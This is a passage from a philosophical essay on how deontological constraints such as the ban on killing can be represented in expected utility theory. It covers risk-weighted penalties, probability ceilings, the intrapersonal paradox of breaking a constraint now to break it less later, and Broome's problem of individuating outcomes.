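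An agent with the squared cost can therefore lower the total cost of a risk by dividing it up. Tenenbaum (2017), in *Action, Deontology, and Risk*, describes a man who may not shoot at Mary with a six-chamber revolver that holds four bullets. He asks whether he may instead fire each of six such revolvers at her once, with one bullet in each. The chance of killing her is almost exactly two in three either way, but the squared cost is 444 for the single shot and at most 167 for the six shots together.

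The squared cost also gives the agent a reason to avoid information. Suppose she thinks there is a 4 per cent chance that someone is under the bridge. The risk costs 1.6, so wrecking the bridge is worth 3.4. She could first take a free look in poor light. The look is equally likely to lower her probability to 0 or raise it to 8 per cent. If it falls to 0, wrecking the bridge is worth 5. If it rises to 8 per cent, the risk costs 6.4 and she should leave the bridge alone, which is worth 0. Looking first is worth 2.5 on average, so she would rather not look. An agent with a proportional cost never has this reason to refuse free information.

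The penalty can also rise more slowly than the risk. If it is 100√p, where p is the probability of killing someone, a single 10 per cent risk has a penalty of about 32, while ten risks of 1 per cent have a total penalty of 100. This suits someone who cares most about being certain not to kill, since the first small risk adds the most. But it also heavily penalizes everyday risks. A one-in-a-million chance of killing a pedestrian has a penalty of 0.1, a thousand times as much as with a proportional penalty of 100p.

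A fixed ceiling on the probability of a violation, which machine-learning researchers also use, is an extreme kind of bend. Risks below the ceiling carry no penalty, and risks above it are forbidden. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts a case from Frank Jackson and Michael Smith that shows the difficulty. Two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and you can stop them only by shooting them. You may kill someone who is doing this on purpose, but never someone who is doing it by accident. Suppose the ceiling is 10 per cent and each skier has an independent 6 per cent chance of being innocent. You may then shoot either one, but not both, because the chance that at least one is innocent is 11.6 per cent. If we judge each shot separately to avoid this, you may shoot both skiers with two bullets but not with one bullet that passes through both.

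Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch replied that the ceiling should apply to each potential victim's risk, not to the total. You may then shoot both skiers, however many bullets you use. But the same puzzle arises when one person faces several small risks. Michael Huemer added that, under this rule, it is better to expose each person in a crowd to a risk just below the ceiling than to expose one person to a risk just above it, even if someone in the crowd will almost certainly be harmed.

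### Why the risk might matter

Lazar holds that killings are more wrongful when they were more likely, because they show the victim greater disrespect. For example, a soldier who kills an innocent person shows more disrespect the more likely it was, when he acted, that the victim was innocent. Suppose a killing has a disvalue of 500 + 500p, where p is the probability that the act would kill. The disvalue is then 1000 if the agent was certain to kill and only slightly more than 500 if the chance was small. The expected disvalue of wrecking the bridge is 500p + 500p², and the agent may accept a risk of just under one in 100.

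Lazar adjusts the utilities here rather than the probability weights, because the right adjustment depends on the duty. If someone in the world will die in the next five minutes and a phone call from you could save them, you still have no duty to call, because you cannot know whom to ring. But if you kill someone in an accident you could not have foreseen, Lazar thinks you have still breached a duty to them, though you may be fully excused. A single rule for reweighting probabilities, like Buchak's, would not capture this difference. If the adjustment has to vary with what is at stake in each outcome, including it in the outcome's utility is simpler.

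Lazar's example concerns killings that actually happen, but his reason seems to apply equally to an agent who takes a large risk and happens to kill no one. She too has disrespected the sleeper, or would have if there had been a sleeper. If disrespect is what matters, at least part of the disvalue should be assigned to harmless outcomes as well. Tenenbaum doubts that we can work out how much. He asks whether risking disrespect is always a form of disrespect and, if it is, whether the disrespect is proportional to the risk. Basing constraints on respect does not commit us to answering yes to either question.

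Some philosophers go further and treat the risk itself as a harm. In "Is Risk a Harm?" (2003), Claire Finkelstein argued that exposing someone to a risk harms them even if nothing comes of it. John Oberdiek instead explains the wrong as a loss of autonomy, because someone whom others put at risk has fewer safe options, even if she is never hurt. These views fit less well in the bridge case, where the risk exists only relative to what the agent knows, because the sleeper either is there or isn't. It is hard to see how the agent's ignorance alone could harm anybody, although it may make what she does disrespectful.

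Critics object that a right not to be put at risk would condemn far too much, since nearly everyone who drives to the shops exposes others to some risk. According to Lee-Stronach's *Morality Under Risk* (2018), Judith Jarvis Thomson argued that theories with such a right give unacceptable verdicts about which acts violate rights. Sven Ove Hansson answers that a risk is acceptable if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed to it. A pedestrian may have no complaint against ordinary drivers if she benefits from a system that lets people drive. On this view, two acts with the same p can have different disutilities, so p alone does not determine them.

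Tenenbaum denies that imposing a risk is a wrong of its own kind. He thinks we must explain its wrongness by what the agent would have done if the risk had come true. Contractualists disagree about a similar question. Some consider each person's prospects in advance, so they can allow everyone to drive, because each person gains convenience in return for a tiny risk. Others ask whether allowing this is justifiable to the few people who will in fact die.

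### Outcomes that record their own chances

Lazar's proposal and the schemes that assign negative utility to risk all need outcomes such as K, in which the agent killed someone after taking a 10 per cent risk. Let H be the outcome in which the same risk turned out to be harmless. Under von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms, the agent must rank every prospect over her outcomes, including one that gives K with probability 0.9 and H with probability 0.1. No act could have this prospect, because the act would carry a 90 per cent risk of killing someone, but K and H both specify a 10 per cent risk.

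K can have a probability below 0.1. For example, if the agent tosses a coin and takes the 10 per cent risk only if it lands heads, K has a probability of 0.05 and H has a probability of 0.45. But H is always nine times as likely as K, so her choices depend on u(H) and u(K) only through the weighted average 0.9 × u(H) + 0.1 × u(K), which is −95 on all three schemes in the bridge case. We can therefore learn from her choices how the total disutility varies with the risk, including whether it does so linearly, but not how much of it is due to the violation.

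H. Orri Stefánsson and Richard Bradley avoid impossible prospects by using Jeffrey's theory, in which a claim about chances is a proposition like any other. Their paper "How Valuable Are Chances?" (2015) examines a condition called Chance Neutrality. It requires that, once we take it as settled whether something happened, the chance it had of happening should not matter. An agent who satisfies this condition thinks that killing someone after taking a 10 per cent risk is exactly as bad as killing someone after taking a 90 per cent risk. Let X be the proposition that she kills someone. They show how the expected utility formula depends on the condition:

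1. In Jeffrey's theory, the desirability of a chance x of X is the average desirability of "X, after a chance of x" and "not X, after a chance of x", weighted by their probabilities given that chance.
2. Someone who knows the chance of an event should be exactly that confident that it will happen. This rule, which David Lewis named the Principal Principle, makes the two weights x and 1 − x.
3. By Chance Neutrality, "X, after a chance of x" is exactly as desirable as X, and likewise for "not X".
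4. The desirability of the chance is therefore x × Des(X) + (1 − x) × Des(not X), which is the expected utility formula.

Stefánsson and Bradley accept the Principal Principle but deny that rationality requires Chance Neutrality. An agent may therefore care about chances in themselves, and the disvalue she attaches to a risk of killing need not be proportional to the risk. In Jeffrey's theory, she never has to rank K with a probability of 0.9 as the result of a 10 per cent risk, because the ranking excludes contradictions. Their argument concerns objective chances, like those of a coin toss, but the sleeper is already either under the bridge or not. To apply their approach to that case, we have to replace the chance of a killing with its probability on the agent's evidence.

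Paul Weirich reaches a similar conclusion in "Risk as a Consequence" (2020). He argues that if someone cares about the risk an act creates, that risk must count among the act's consequences. Otherwise expected utility maximization cannot explain why her preferences are rational. The representation theorems leave the risk out, but Weirich wants a principle that explains preferences, and the theorems do not provide one. He also denies that the principle becomes trivial if consequences include everything the agent cares about. He takes utilities to measure how strongly she wants things, not merely to summarize her choices, so she can still violate the principle. She does so if she minds the risk of wrecking the bridge more than she wants to save the five and wrecks it anyway. An observer who knew only her choices could not detect this violation. Buchak, among others, objects to redescribing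 outcomes to include such risks.

The best-known case in which people seem to value a chance comes from the economist Peter Diamond's 1967 reply to John Harsanyi, who had used expected utility theory to argue for a form of utilitarianism. Suppose that only one of two people, Ann and Ben, can have some good, and the outcome would have the same utility, u, whoever got it. Diamond thought it better to toss a fair coin than to give the good to Ann, because the coin gives Ben a fair chance. But if the outcomes record only who gets the good, the coin toss is worth ½u + ½u = u, the same as giving it to Ann, and preferring the coin violates the independence axiom. We can remove the violation by counting "Ann gets it after a fair toss" as a better outcome than "Ann gets it without one". Like K, this outcome cannot occur with certainty, since Ben must have had an even chance.

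Someone might also want disutility to be nonlinear in risk because they care about spreading risk fairly. Suppose the agent can stop the murderers by wrecking either of two bridges, and there is a 6 per cent chance that Ann is under one and a 6 per cent chance that Ben is under the other. If she picks Ann's bridge, a disutility of 1000p² for each person comes to 3.6. If she tosses a coin, each of them faces a 3 per cent risk and the total is 1.8. She is just as likely to kill someone either way, but tossing the coin is better under the squared disutility, and Diamond would also prefer it.

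The squared cost gives badly wrong answers when a risk is spread over enough people. In another of Tenenbaum's cases, driving to buy running shoes will release a virus that is almost certain to kill one person. Each of seven billion people has about a one in seven billion chance of being the victim. Squaring these risks and adding them up gives a total cost of less than a millionth, so the agent could drive to buy her shoes. With a proportional cost, the total is about 1000, which rules out the trip.

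### Absolute constraints and a limit on the good

One way to represent an absolute constraint is to give each act two scores, one for violations and one for everything else, and to use the second only to break ties in the first. Unlike a utility of minus infinity, this distinguishes large risks of killing from small ones. But the agent must then minimize her chance of killing, whatever else is at stake. If staying at home carries a one-in-a-million chance of killing someone and rescuing drowning people carries a two-in-a-million chance, she must stay at home however many would drown. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, argues that theories which give some reasons infinitely more weight than others risk becoming irrelevant to decisions, absurdly demanding or paradoxical. Lee-Stronach has tried to avoid such extreme demands by combining the two scores with a rule that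 ignores very small probabilities.

Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019), in *Axiological absolutism and risk*, use ordinary expected utility instead. Their example is the belief that you should save one life rather than prevent any number of mild headaches. The same method, which Black also used in a 2020 paper on absolute prohibitions, can represent a constraint against killing. It limits the total utility of everything else and gives a killing a disutility greater than that limit. Suppose the limit is 100 and the disutility of a killing is 1000. Then saving any number of lives can't justify an act that is certain to kill someone, but saving enough lives can justify a risk of killing of almost 10 per cent.

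For example, let saving n lives be worth 100n / (n + 100). The first life saved is worth about 1, and later ones are worth less and less:

| Lives saved | Value | Highest permitted risk of killing |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.8 | 0.48% |
| 100 | 50 | 5% |
| 900 | 90 | 9% |
| 9,900 | 99 | 9.9% |

A stricter constraint gets a larger penalty. The method works wherever the penalty falls, since the three schemes give each act the same expected utility.

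The drawback is that each further life has to matter less than the one before, which is hard to believe. If the agent has already saved 900 people and the total includes them, saving five more adds only 0.05. She may then take a risk of only about one in 20,000 to save these five, compared with one in 210 if they had been the first. It seems wrong that their claim to rescue depends on how many others she has already saved.

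The results are worse near the limit. Saving 10,000 people for certain is worth slightly more than 99. A 99 per cent chance of saving eight billion is worth slightly less than 99, so the agent should prefer to save the 10,000. If there is a similar limit on how bad deaths can be, she becomes reckless instead, preferring a 99 per cent chance that eight billion people die to the certain death of 10,000.

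She may also choose an option that is worse for everyone. Suppose a thousand people are in danger. She can save one of them, chosen at random, or take a one-in-900 chance of saving all of them. The second option gives each person a better chance of survival. But saving one person is worth 0.99 and the chance of saving everyone is worth about 0.10, so she saves one.

Removing the limit on the value of saving lives creates the opposite problem, because an arbitrarily small chance of saving enough people then outweighs the certain rescue of a thousand. Beckstead and Thomas, in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, call theories with such a limit timid and theories without one reckless, and argue that the difficulty arises for any type of good. A defender of an absolute constraint could apply the limit only in choices that involve a risk of killing. The value of saving the same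 people would then depend on the agent's other options, so one scale would no longer cover all her choices.

### Should we multiply at all?

Tenenbaum thinks defenders of constraints should not multiply values by probabilities. He calls any theory that judges risky acts in this way a version of the multiplicative model, including theories with a ceiling on risk. Multiplying makes sense for someone who wants as much of something as possible, because the result is the amount she can expect. But a defender of constraints is not trying to bring about as little killing as possible. If killing is wrong because it violates a demand that the victim can make on the killer, it is unclear what a tenth of that wrong represents when the risk of killing is one in ten.

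He accepts that risk matters. In one of his examples, a driver may not take his truck across farmland where children often play, and the drive does not become permissible when the school holidays start and even more children are about. But this shows only that raising the risk of harm never makes a forbidden act permissible, which is also true under many rules that involve no multiplication.

Tenenbaum proposes instead that killing someone, endangering someone and imposing a trivial risk are different types of act, with different rules. For example, you may endanger someone only to secure a very significant good, but you may impose a trivial risk to secure a small one. Probability helps to determine the type of an act but may not settle it. Tenenbaum is such a bad shot that firing at someone from ten metres away might be less likely to kill them than driving them home, yet only the shooting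 counts as endangering them.

Because the boundaries between these types are vague, Tenenbaum thinks a tiny difference in risk should not turn a forbidden act into a permissible one. Suppose you may not fire at an attacker because a bystander is running into the line of fire. Aiming one millimetre to the side would make you slightly less likely to hit her, but surely would not make it permissible to fire. The continuity axiom implies that this cannot hold for every step, since there must be some exact risk at which you are indifferent, which was one in 200 in the bridge case. A defender of expected utility can treat that figure as a precise stand-in for a vague limit. Tenenbaum replies that on a standard account of imprecise values, some tiny step still changes the verdict however we make the values precise.

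Tenenbaum's own view has trouble with cases where the stakes change but the probabilities stay the same. A man charges children to pet his llama, which he knows doesn't spit. He then learns that the next child is so allergic that the llama's saliva would leave her in agony for life. He should probably now turn her away, though the llama is no more likely to spit than before. The multiplicative model explains this easily, because it multiplies the same probability by a much greater harm. Tenenbaum suggests that when the stakes rise, the man no longer knows that the llama won't spit, so letting the child pet it becomes an act of endangering her. This relies on a disputed claim about knowledge, which he does not try to settle.

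Tenenbaum makes a stronger case with repeated acts. Suppose you take your dog to an office where one colleague has a severe allergy. She would be in danger only if she got stuck in a lift with the dog. An occasional ride with the dog imposes a minimal risk, and Tenenbaum thinks it is permissible. If you then get a job as the lift operator and bring the dog every day, the total risk becomes serious, and he thinks this is wrong. It is hard to get both verdicts from a proportional cost. If the benefit of each ride exceeds its expected cost, and the benefits add up, then the total benefit of ten thousand rides exceeds their total expected cost. Tenenbaum explains the difference by treating bringing the dog every day as a further act, whose moral status does not follow from that of each ride. He uses the same idea to forbid firing the six revolvers at Mary.

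This gives the verdicts he wants but no general method for deciding which series of acts to judge together. Lee-Stronach objects to such informal standards, including permitting "reasonable" or "acceptable" risks, because they often conceal the values and probabilities that decide the matter. He also points out that people's intuitions about risk are unreliable, partly because people give too much weight to small probabilities. Expected value theory gives consistent verdicts about cases that nobody has considered, and when two people disagree, it shows whether they disagree about the values or the axioms. Tenenbaum denies that a mathematical function matching the verdicts of the best theory of constraints would explain them, though he does not deny that such a function could exist. The more complicated the function has to be, the less likely he thinks it is to explain the verdicts.

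## May an agent break a constraint now in order to break it less later?

So far the agent has weighed her own violation against deaths or other people's violations, but she may also have to weigh it against her own violations at another time. Suppose that last week she hid a bomb that will kill two innocent people tomorrow. She now regrets this, but she can stop the bomb only by killing one innocent person today. Johnson (2019) calls the problem in such cases the intrapersonal paradox of deontology. In the usual paradox, other people will commit the killings that the agent could prevent, whereas here she will have committed them herself.

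### One killing today or two tomorrow

An agent-relative ranking treats the agent's own violations as worse than anyone else's, but it treats all of her own violations alike. On the scale from the bridge case, each killing by the agent has a value of −1000. The outcome is worth −1000 if she kills today and −2000 if she lets the bomb go off, so on this ranking she must kill. Agent-relative value stops her from killing to prevent other people's murders, but when only her own violations are at stake, it works just like Nozick's utilitarianism of rights.

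We can block this result by making value time-relative, so that an agent's ranking of outcomes may differ from one moment to another. Today's ranking assigns −1000 only to a killing she commits today. It assigns −1 to each death from last week's bomb, as it does to any other death. Killing today is then worth −1000 and letting the bomb go off is worth −2, so she must not kill. If she has to decide tomorrow whether to kill someone, that killing will be worth −1000 in tomorrow's ranking.

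This solution requires a strange account of value. As S. Andrew Schroeder notes, a lie I tell now must count as many times worse than my own future lies, not just other people's lies, and infinitely worse if the constraint is absolute. Christopher Woodard objects that such a theory assigns very different values to acts that are otherwise morally much alike, which he finds hard to believe.

### Should she kill the one?

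Many defenders of constraints think an agent should not break a constraint now in order to break it less later. Portmore's *Consequentializing Agent-Centered Restrictions* describes the view, which Nozick made standard, that a constraint limits what an agent may do in pursuit of any goal, including the goal of committing fewer violations herself. The reason is the Kantian idea that nobody may sacrifice a person for other ends without that person's consent, and that people have a dignity that cannot be traded for anything, even for more dignity. The person she would kill today could fairly complain that he is being made to suffer for her crime.

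This reason concerns the victim, so it doesn't matter who would commit the other killings or when. Kamm's appeal to inviolability has the same implication. Bruns (2021), in *The Paradox of Deontology*, develops it into a theory that gives a person's moral standing priority over what happens to her. He contrasts it with an approach on which each of us should attend first to our own moral conduct. That approach makes the bomb case hard, because an agent who cares about her own record has a reason to prefer committing one killing to committing two.

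Some philosophers try to keep the focus on the agent without allowing her to break a constraint now in order to break it less later. Steuwer, in *Constraints, you, and your victims*, bases constraints on the relation between an agent and her would-be victims, and argues that this explains why she may not violate a constraint to minimize her own violations. Johnson rejects what she calls mere agent-relativity, the view that an agent may violate a constraint to reduce her total number of violations, and defends a view that is relative to both agents and times. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Portmore leaves it open whether consequentializers can explain why an agent may not minimize her own violations. His appeal to special responsibility doesn't obviously help, since an agent is as responsible for a bomb she planted last week as for what she does today.

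The main argument on the other side comes from Hammerton (2020), in *Deontic Constraints are Maximizing Rules*. He uses promises instead of killings. Sylvia has made comparable promises to Asha, Beth and César, and can keep either the one to César or the other two. In one version all three promises are due now. In the other, the promise to César is due now and the other two are due next week. Four rules that all forbid her to break a promise in order to stop strangers breaking theirs give different answers here:

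| Rule | All three promises due now | César's due now, the others next week |
|---|---|---|
| Never break a promise | Both options are wrong | Both options are wrong |
| Never break a promise if you are able to keep your promises | No verdict | No verdict |
| Break as few promises as possible overall | Break the promise to César | Break the promise to César |
| At each moment, break as few promises as possible at that moment | Break the promise to César | Keep the promise to César |

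Minimizing overall matches the agent-relative ranking, and minimizing at each moment matches the time-relative one. Hammerton argues that the other two rules fail because they give Sylvia no guidance. If she could also break all three promises, all three of her options would be wrong under a flat prohibition, which would give her no reason even to avoid the worst one. The prohibition becomes redundant if we add an overriding rule that someone who cannot keep every promise should break as few as possible, because the added rule then determines every verdict. Hammerton notes that deontologists have mostly preferred the rules he rejects, while consequentializers such as Sen, Dreier, Louise and Portmore have preferred minimizing rules.

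According to Hammerton, Johnson replies that Sylvia ought to break the promise to César although doing so is wrong. On this view, calling the act wrong means that she should feel guilty about it, not that she has most reason to avoid it. Hammerton answers with a case in which someone confesses in advance that he will have to break a promise, makes amends and is forgiven. When he later breaks it, no further guilt seems appropriate. Hammerton concludes that the wrong lay in whatever made breaking the promise unavoidable.

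Hammerton's argument shows that a theory of constraints must cover unavoidable violations, but it gives weaker support for killing someone in the bomb case. He notes that Sylvia uses nobody as a mere means. In the bomb case, the agent would use one person's death to save two others, which many constraints forbid. A defender of constraints could accept minimizing broken promises in Sylvia's case and still reject minimizing killings in the bomb case.

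### The Monday and Tuesday problem

Cote (2021), in *A Diachronic Consistency Argument for Minimizing One's Own Rights Violations*, argues that we have a duty to violate some rights now when this is necessary to prevent ourselves from violating more later. He derives this duty from widely accepted consistency requirements on choice. The following example shows how a time-relative agent can violate these requirements.

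The agent learns on Monday that on Tuesday she will be able to save five people by killing one. She has a stock of medicine, and one person dies for each dose she gives up, so giving up one dose counts as a loss of 1.

1. On Monday, a killing on Tuesday counts as an ordinary death, so its value is 5 − 1 = 4. She suspects that she will not go through with it. She therefore pays 1 for a contract under which she forfeits 2,000 doses if she fails to kill.
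2. On Tuesday, the killing is a present violation, so its value is 5 − 1000 = −995. Paying the forfeit would be worth −2000. The other party offers to release her for 10, and she accepts.
3. She has killed nobody and the five have died, as they would have if she had done nothing on Monday. She has also lost 11 doses.

She loses because she changes her ranking overnight without learning anything new. Both rankings place the result 11 below doing nothing. Her ranking on each day is transitive, so her loss does not come from circular preferences, unlike that of the academic whose dean charged her for each swap.

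An agent who foresees Tuesday's choice can avoid this by reasoning backwards. On Monday she works out that if she signs, she will pay for her release. Signing is therefore worth −1 − 10 = −11 and doing nothing is worth 0, so she doesn't sign. She loses no medicine, although she passes up a plan worth 3 on Monday's ranking.

But foresight helps only because she can buy her release. If she could not, she would know on Monday that she would kill on Tuesday rather than pay the forfeit. Signing would be worth 4 − 1 = 3, so she would sign. An agent with a strong constraint against killing who reasons perfectly would therefore arrange for herself to kill. She might instead resolve on Monday to kill and stick to the plan without a contract. Her constraint would then stop her only when an opportunity to kill came up without warning.

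### Is binding oneself already a violation?

A natural reply is that signing the contract is itself a violation, or at least imposes a risk of one. Hammerton gives two cases that support this reply. In one, someone sets up a computer program that will take money from your account and that he cannot switch off. In the other, someone releases a drone that will hunt you down days later. Plausibly, each person does wrong when he sets the process going. In the fraud case, the person could admit his guilt and accept your forgiveness before the money is gone.

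If we subtract the full 1000 when the agent signs a contract that she cannot escape, signing has a value of 5 − 1000 − 1 = −996, and she refuses. If she will go on to kill only with probability q, its value is 5q − 1000q − 1, which is negative for every q. Unlike the drone, the contract leaves her a choice on Tuesday, so a defender may want to count the killing as wrong too. Hammerton considers it implausible to blame someone twice for what is essentially one mistake.

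Penalizing the contract does not cover failures to prevent a violation. Suppose the agent could act on Monday to stop herself from murdering someone on Tuesday. A time-relative ranking that counts this murder as an ordinary death lets her give up at most 1 unit of value to prevent it, no more than she would give up to prevent a murder by a stranger. Hammerton makes a similar point about promises. If I can easily prevent myself from breaking a promise tomorrow, and nothing else is at stake, it is clearly wrong not to do so. The rule of minimizing violations at each moment doesn't explain why, so anyone who accepts it needs a further rule about future violations.

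The further rule must give those violations some weight. Let d be the weight that today's ranking gives to a killing she will commit later, and let a killing today have a weight of 1000. If d is 1000, we are back with the agent-relative ranking, which requires her to kill one person to stop the bomb. If d is lower, Monday's ranking favours a Tuesday killing that would save more than d but fewer than 1000 people, while Tuesday's ranking opposes it.

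| Cost today of killing someone later (d) | She will kill one today to avoid killing later | Monday and Tuesday disagree if a Tuesday killing would save |
|---|---|---|
| 1000 | 2 or more | Never |
| 400 | 3 or more | 401 to 999 people |
| 10 | 101 or more | 11 to 999 people |
| 1 | 1,001 or more | 2 to 999 people |

If d is 10, she would take some trouble to stop herself from killing on Tuesday, and she would not sign the contract to kill one person and save five, but she would sign a similar contract to save 20. No value of d both makes it wrong for her to kill one person today to avoid killing two later and keeps the rankings on the two days in agreement.

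If a shared ranking of Dougherty's or Setiya's kind stays the same at all times, it implies that the agent should not kill to stop her bomb, and that on Monday she should not want herself to kill on Tuesday. The drawback is the escalating badness that Chappell found in Setiya's view.

This raises the question of what someone who accepts a constraint should hope for when the choice is not hers to make. *No-one can reasonably want others to successfully follow it*, a post about the paper "Preference and Prevention", contrasts "quiet" and "robust" deontology. Both hold that you must not kill one person to save five, but only the robust deontologist concludes that others should hope you refrain. On Monday, the time-relative agent takes the quiet view of her own choice on Tuesday. *Why Constraints are Agent Neutral*, on Philosophy News, argues against the view that bystanders should prefer the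 wrongful killing. If that is right, it is hard to see why Monday's agent should be an exception.

### A small risk now or a larger one later

The same conflict arises when the agent only risks a violation. Suppose the bomb she hid has a 3 per cent chance of going off tomorrow and killing one passer-by, and will be harmless after that. She can try to defuse it now, with a 1 per cent chance of setting it off and killing one person. On the agent-relative ranking, trying to defuse it is worth −0.01 × 1000 = −10 and leaving it is worth −0.03 × 1000 = −30, so she should try to defuse it. On the time-relative ranking, with later killings counted at 1, trying to defuse it is still worth −10 but leaving it is worth only −0.03, so she should leave it.

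This is a serious objection to the time-relative ranking, because the same passer-by might be in danger on both days. Defusing the bomb would then cut his risk from 3 per cent to 1 per cent, and he would surely want the agent to try. A defender who bases constraints on respect for the victim can permit this, since the agent would not be sacrificing him for anyone. The case is harder if the attempt endangers Ann and the bomb endangers Ben, because the agent would be imposing a new risk on Ann to undo a larger one that she had already imposed on Ben.

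Portmore describes a constraint against risking murder that has a similar limitation. An agent may not take more than a probability n of murdering someone unless she would save at least 1000 × n lives. She may not, for example, spin a wheel that is certain to save 499 people but has an even chance of killing a bystander, because it would have to save 500. The rule counts only the number of lives, so it doesn't matter whether the people she saves are in danger because of her.

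If the bomb stays live, a time-relative agent may never defuse it. Suppose it has a 3 per cent chance of going off each day, and defusing it always carries the same 1 per cent risk. Defusing it today is worth −10. Defusing it tomorrow is worth about −0.04, because there is a 3 per cent chance that it goes off first and, if it doesn't, a 1 per cent chance that she sets it off. She therefore prefers to wait, and tomorrow she will reason in the same way. Foreseeing this doesn't change her preference, because even a bomb that is certain to kill someone eventually counts as only −1 in today's ranking. If she keeps waiting, there is a 95 per cent chance that it goes off within 100 days. Under the agent-relative ranking, she defuses it today, since waiting a day would be worth about −40 and leaving it for good −1000.

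### One utility function for each moment

On Monday, the time-relative agent ranks "I kill one person on Tuesday and save five" above "I kill nobody on Tuesday and five people die". On Tuesday she reverses this ranking. No single utility function can represent both rankings, so she needs one for Monday, another for Tuesday, and a new one for every later moment at which she might act. Hans and Jens also needed different rankings, but here the different rankings belong to one person.

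Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms concern an agent's preferences at one time. The time-relative agent may satisfy all four every day, and if she does, she maximizes expected utility every day. If we know her utility function for Tuesday and her probabilities, we can predict her choice among the options she has that day.

We can predict a series of her choices in this way only if we also know how she treats her own future choices. With the same two functions, she may lose 11 doses, refuse the contract, or resolve on Monday to kill and do so on Tuesday. She also has a reason to interfere with her own values. On Monday she would give up as much as 4 for a pill that kept Monday's ranking in place on Tuesday, since she would then kill one person and save five. So "she maximizes expected utility" is true of her at each moment but doesn't describe how she acts over a lifetime. It can describe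 an agent whose ranking is relative to her but not to time, because she has one function for all her choices, but that agent will kill one person today to stop the bomb.

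## How finely may outcomes be told apart?

The rankings that represent constraints have included more and more detail in each outcome: who did the killing, when she did it, how likely it was, and what else she could have done. Each addition removed a conflict with the axioms of expected utility. John Broome pointed out that if any difference may separate two outcomes, the axioms no longer rule anything out.

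### Maurice's holiday

Broome gives the example of Maurice, who can go to Rome, go mountaineering or stay at home. He prefers Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him, and he prefers home to Rome because cities bore him. But he prefers mountaineering to home, because he thinks it would be cowardly to stay at home when he could be in the mountains. Choosing Rome over the mountains seems to him cultured, not cowardly. His preferences are circular and so violate transitivity, but he has an understandable reason for each.

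The usual remedy is to treat staying at home as two outcomes, depending on what he gave up for it. His preferences then form a line:

home instead of Rome > Rome > mountaineering > home instead of mountaineering

Unfortunately, the same remedy works for people with much worse reasons. In *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, Filipović (2024) describes an investor called Herb, whose only aim is a high return. Herb hates the idea of buying Fiat shares when the alternative is Volkswagen, and Volkswagen shares when the alternative is Renault, but he likes buying Fiat when the alternative is Renault. He therefore prefers Fiat to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat. If we split Fiat as we split home, his preferences become consistent too.

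We can remove any circle of preferences by splitting one of its members into separate outcomes. If an agent's circles overlap, we can treat each option as a different outcome for each alternative it is compared with. Five options allow ten pairwise choices, so there are 20 outcomes, and each occurs in only one choice. Transitivity applies only when the same outcome occurs in more than one comparison, so it never applies to this agent's choices. Dietrich and List's pairs of an option and a situation extend the method to choices between more than two options.

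The problem, often called the emptiness problem, also affects the other axioms. An agent who refuses any chance of killing, however tiny, violates continuity. But if we count a killing after a one-in-a-million risk as a different outcome from a killing after a one-in-a-thousand risk, the gambles she refuses have different worst outcomes, and none of her actual choices violates the axiom.

### Broome's test

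In *Weighing Goods* (1991), Broome described two ways to restrict such splitting:

- *The principle of individuation.* Two outcomes are distinct if and only if some difference between them makes it rational to prefer one to the other.
- *The rational requirement of indifference.* An agent may draw whatever distinctions she likes, but she must be indifferent between two outcomes unless some difference between them makes a preference rational.

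Broome uses "justifier" for a difference that makes a preference rational, and he regards the two rules as essentially the same. Herb's case shows why. If the alternative he turned down is not a justifier, then under the principle there is only one Fiat outcome, and his preferences remain circular. Under the requirement there may be two Fiat outcomes, but he must rank them equally, so he still ranks Fiat above Renault, Renault above Volkswagen, and Volkswagen above Fiat.

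For Broome, a difference between two outcomes justifies distinguishing them if it makes one better or worse than the other. Maurice's case therefore depends on whether staying at home when he could be climbing really would be cowardly. If so, it is a worse outcome than staying at home when he could be in Rome, and he may distinguish them.

It is harder to say what else counts. Filipović changes the example so that Maurice doesn't mind being a coward but would feel silly staying at home to watch a documentary about mountains after refusing to climb one. Filipović argues that we can't tell whether feeling silly makes the outcome worse without first deciding whether Maurice may rationally treat it as a different outcome, which is what the test was supposed to settle. And if feeling silly counts, it is unclear why Herb's hatred does not. The objection shows that the test gives little help in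 unclear cases, but there are still clear ones, such as a difference in which hand Maurice uses to lock his front door.

### The argument against Hume

David Hume wrote that someone who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have a finger scratched is not going against reason. Many decision theorists hold a moderate version of his view, on which no preference is irrational by itself, but a set of preferences can be irrational if its members are inconsistent. The axioms of expected utility appear to fit this view perfectly, since they restrict only combinations of preferences.

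Broome argues that the moderate view is unstable:

1. If any difference may separate two outcomes, the requirement of consistency rules out no pattern of choices.
2. To rule out any pattern, we must therefore hold that some differences do not justify a preference.
3. This implies that preferring one of two such outcomes is irrational, even if the preference fits with all the agent's others.
4. A follower of Hume cannot accept this. She must either allow every pattern of choices or give up the view.

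The argument matters for constraints because, if Broome is right, an agent who ranks "I killed" below "someone else killed" needs a justifier for that ranking. On Hume's view, she needs no defence as long as her other preferences fit with it.

### Two defences of Hume's view

Dreier replied in 1996 that consistency still rules out some preferences after the split. Maurice now prefers home-instead-of-Rome to Rome, and Rome to mountaineering. By transitivity, he must prefer home-instead-of-Rome to mountaineering. He can never face this choice, because if he could go mountaineering, staying at home would no longer be staying at home instead of Rome. Dreier calls such preferences non-practical, but he thinks Maurice can find out what he prefers by imagining the choice without the cowardice. If he would still rather climb, his preferences are inconsistent. They are also irrational if he hadn't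 noticed the circle, or doesn't care what he gives up by staying at home.

Mamou objects with the example of a second traveller, who has the same circular preferences as Maurice for a different reason. She loves skiing and Rome, but going to Rome when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. Nothing in her story suggests that she would prefer home-instead-of-Rome to mountaineering, but her preferences seem as reasonable as Maurice's. Dreier could answer that we should split Rome rather than home, because her reasons distinguish two trips to Rome. We would then check whether she would rather be in Rome without the homesickness than at home. This answer is plausible, but it requires us to know her reasons before we can tell which preferences to check.

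Filipović objects that Herb can pass Dreier's test too, provided he would prefer Fiat-instead-of-Renault to Volkswagen if he could have it, as he may well do given how he feels. Passing the test doesn't make his investments look any more sensible. Dreier might reply that a theory of consistency shouldn't count a man as irrational if his odd feelings fit together. But then people would count as irrational only for preferences about choices that nobody can offer them, so their actual choices could never show that they were irrational.

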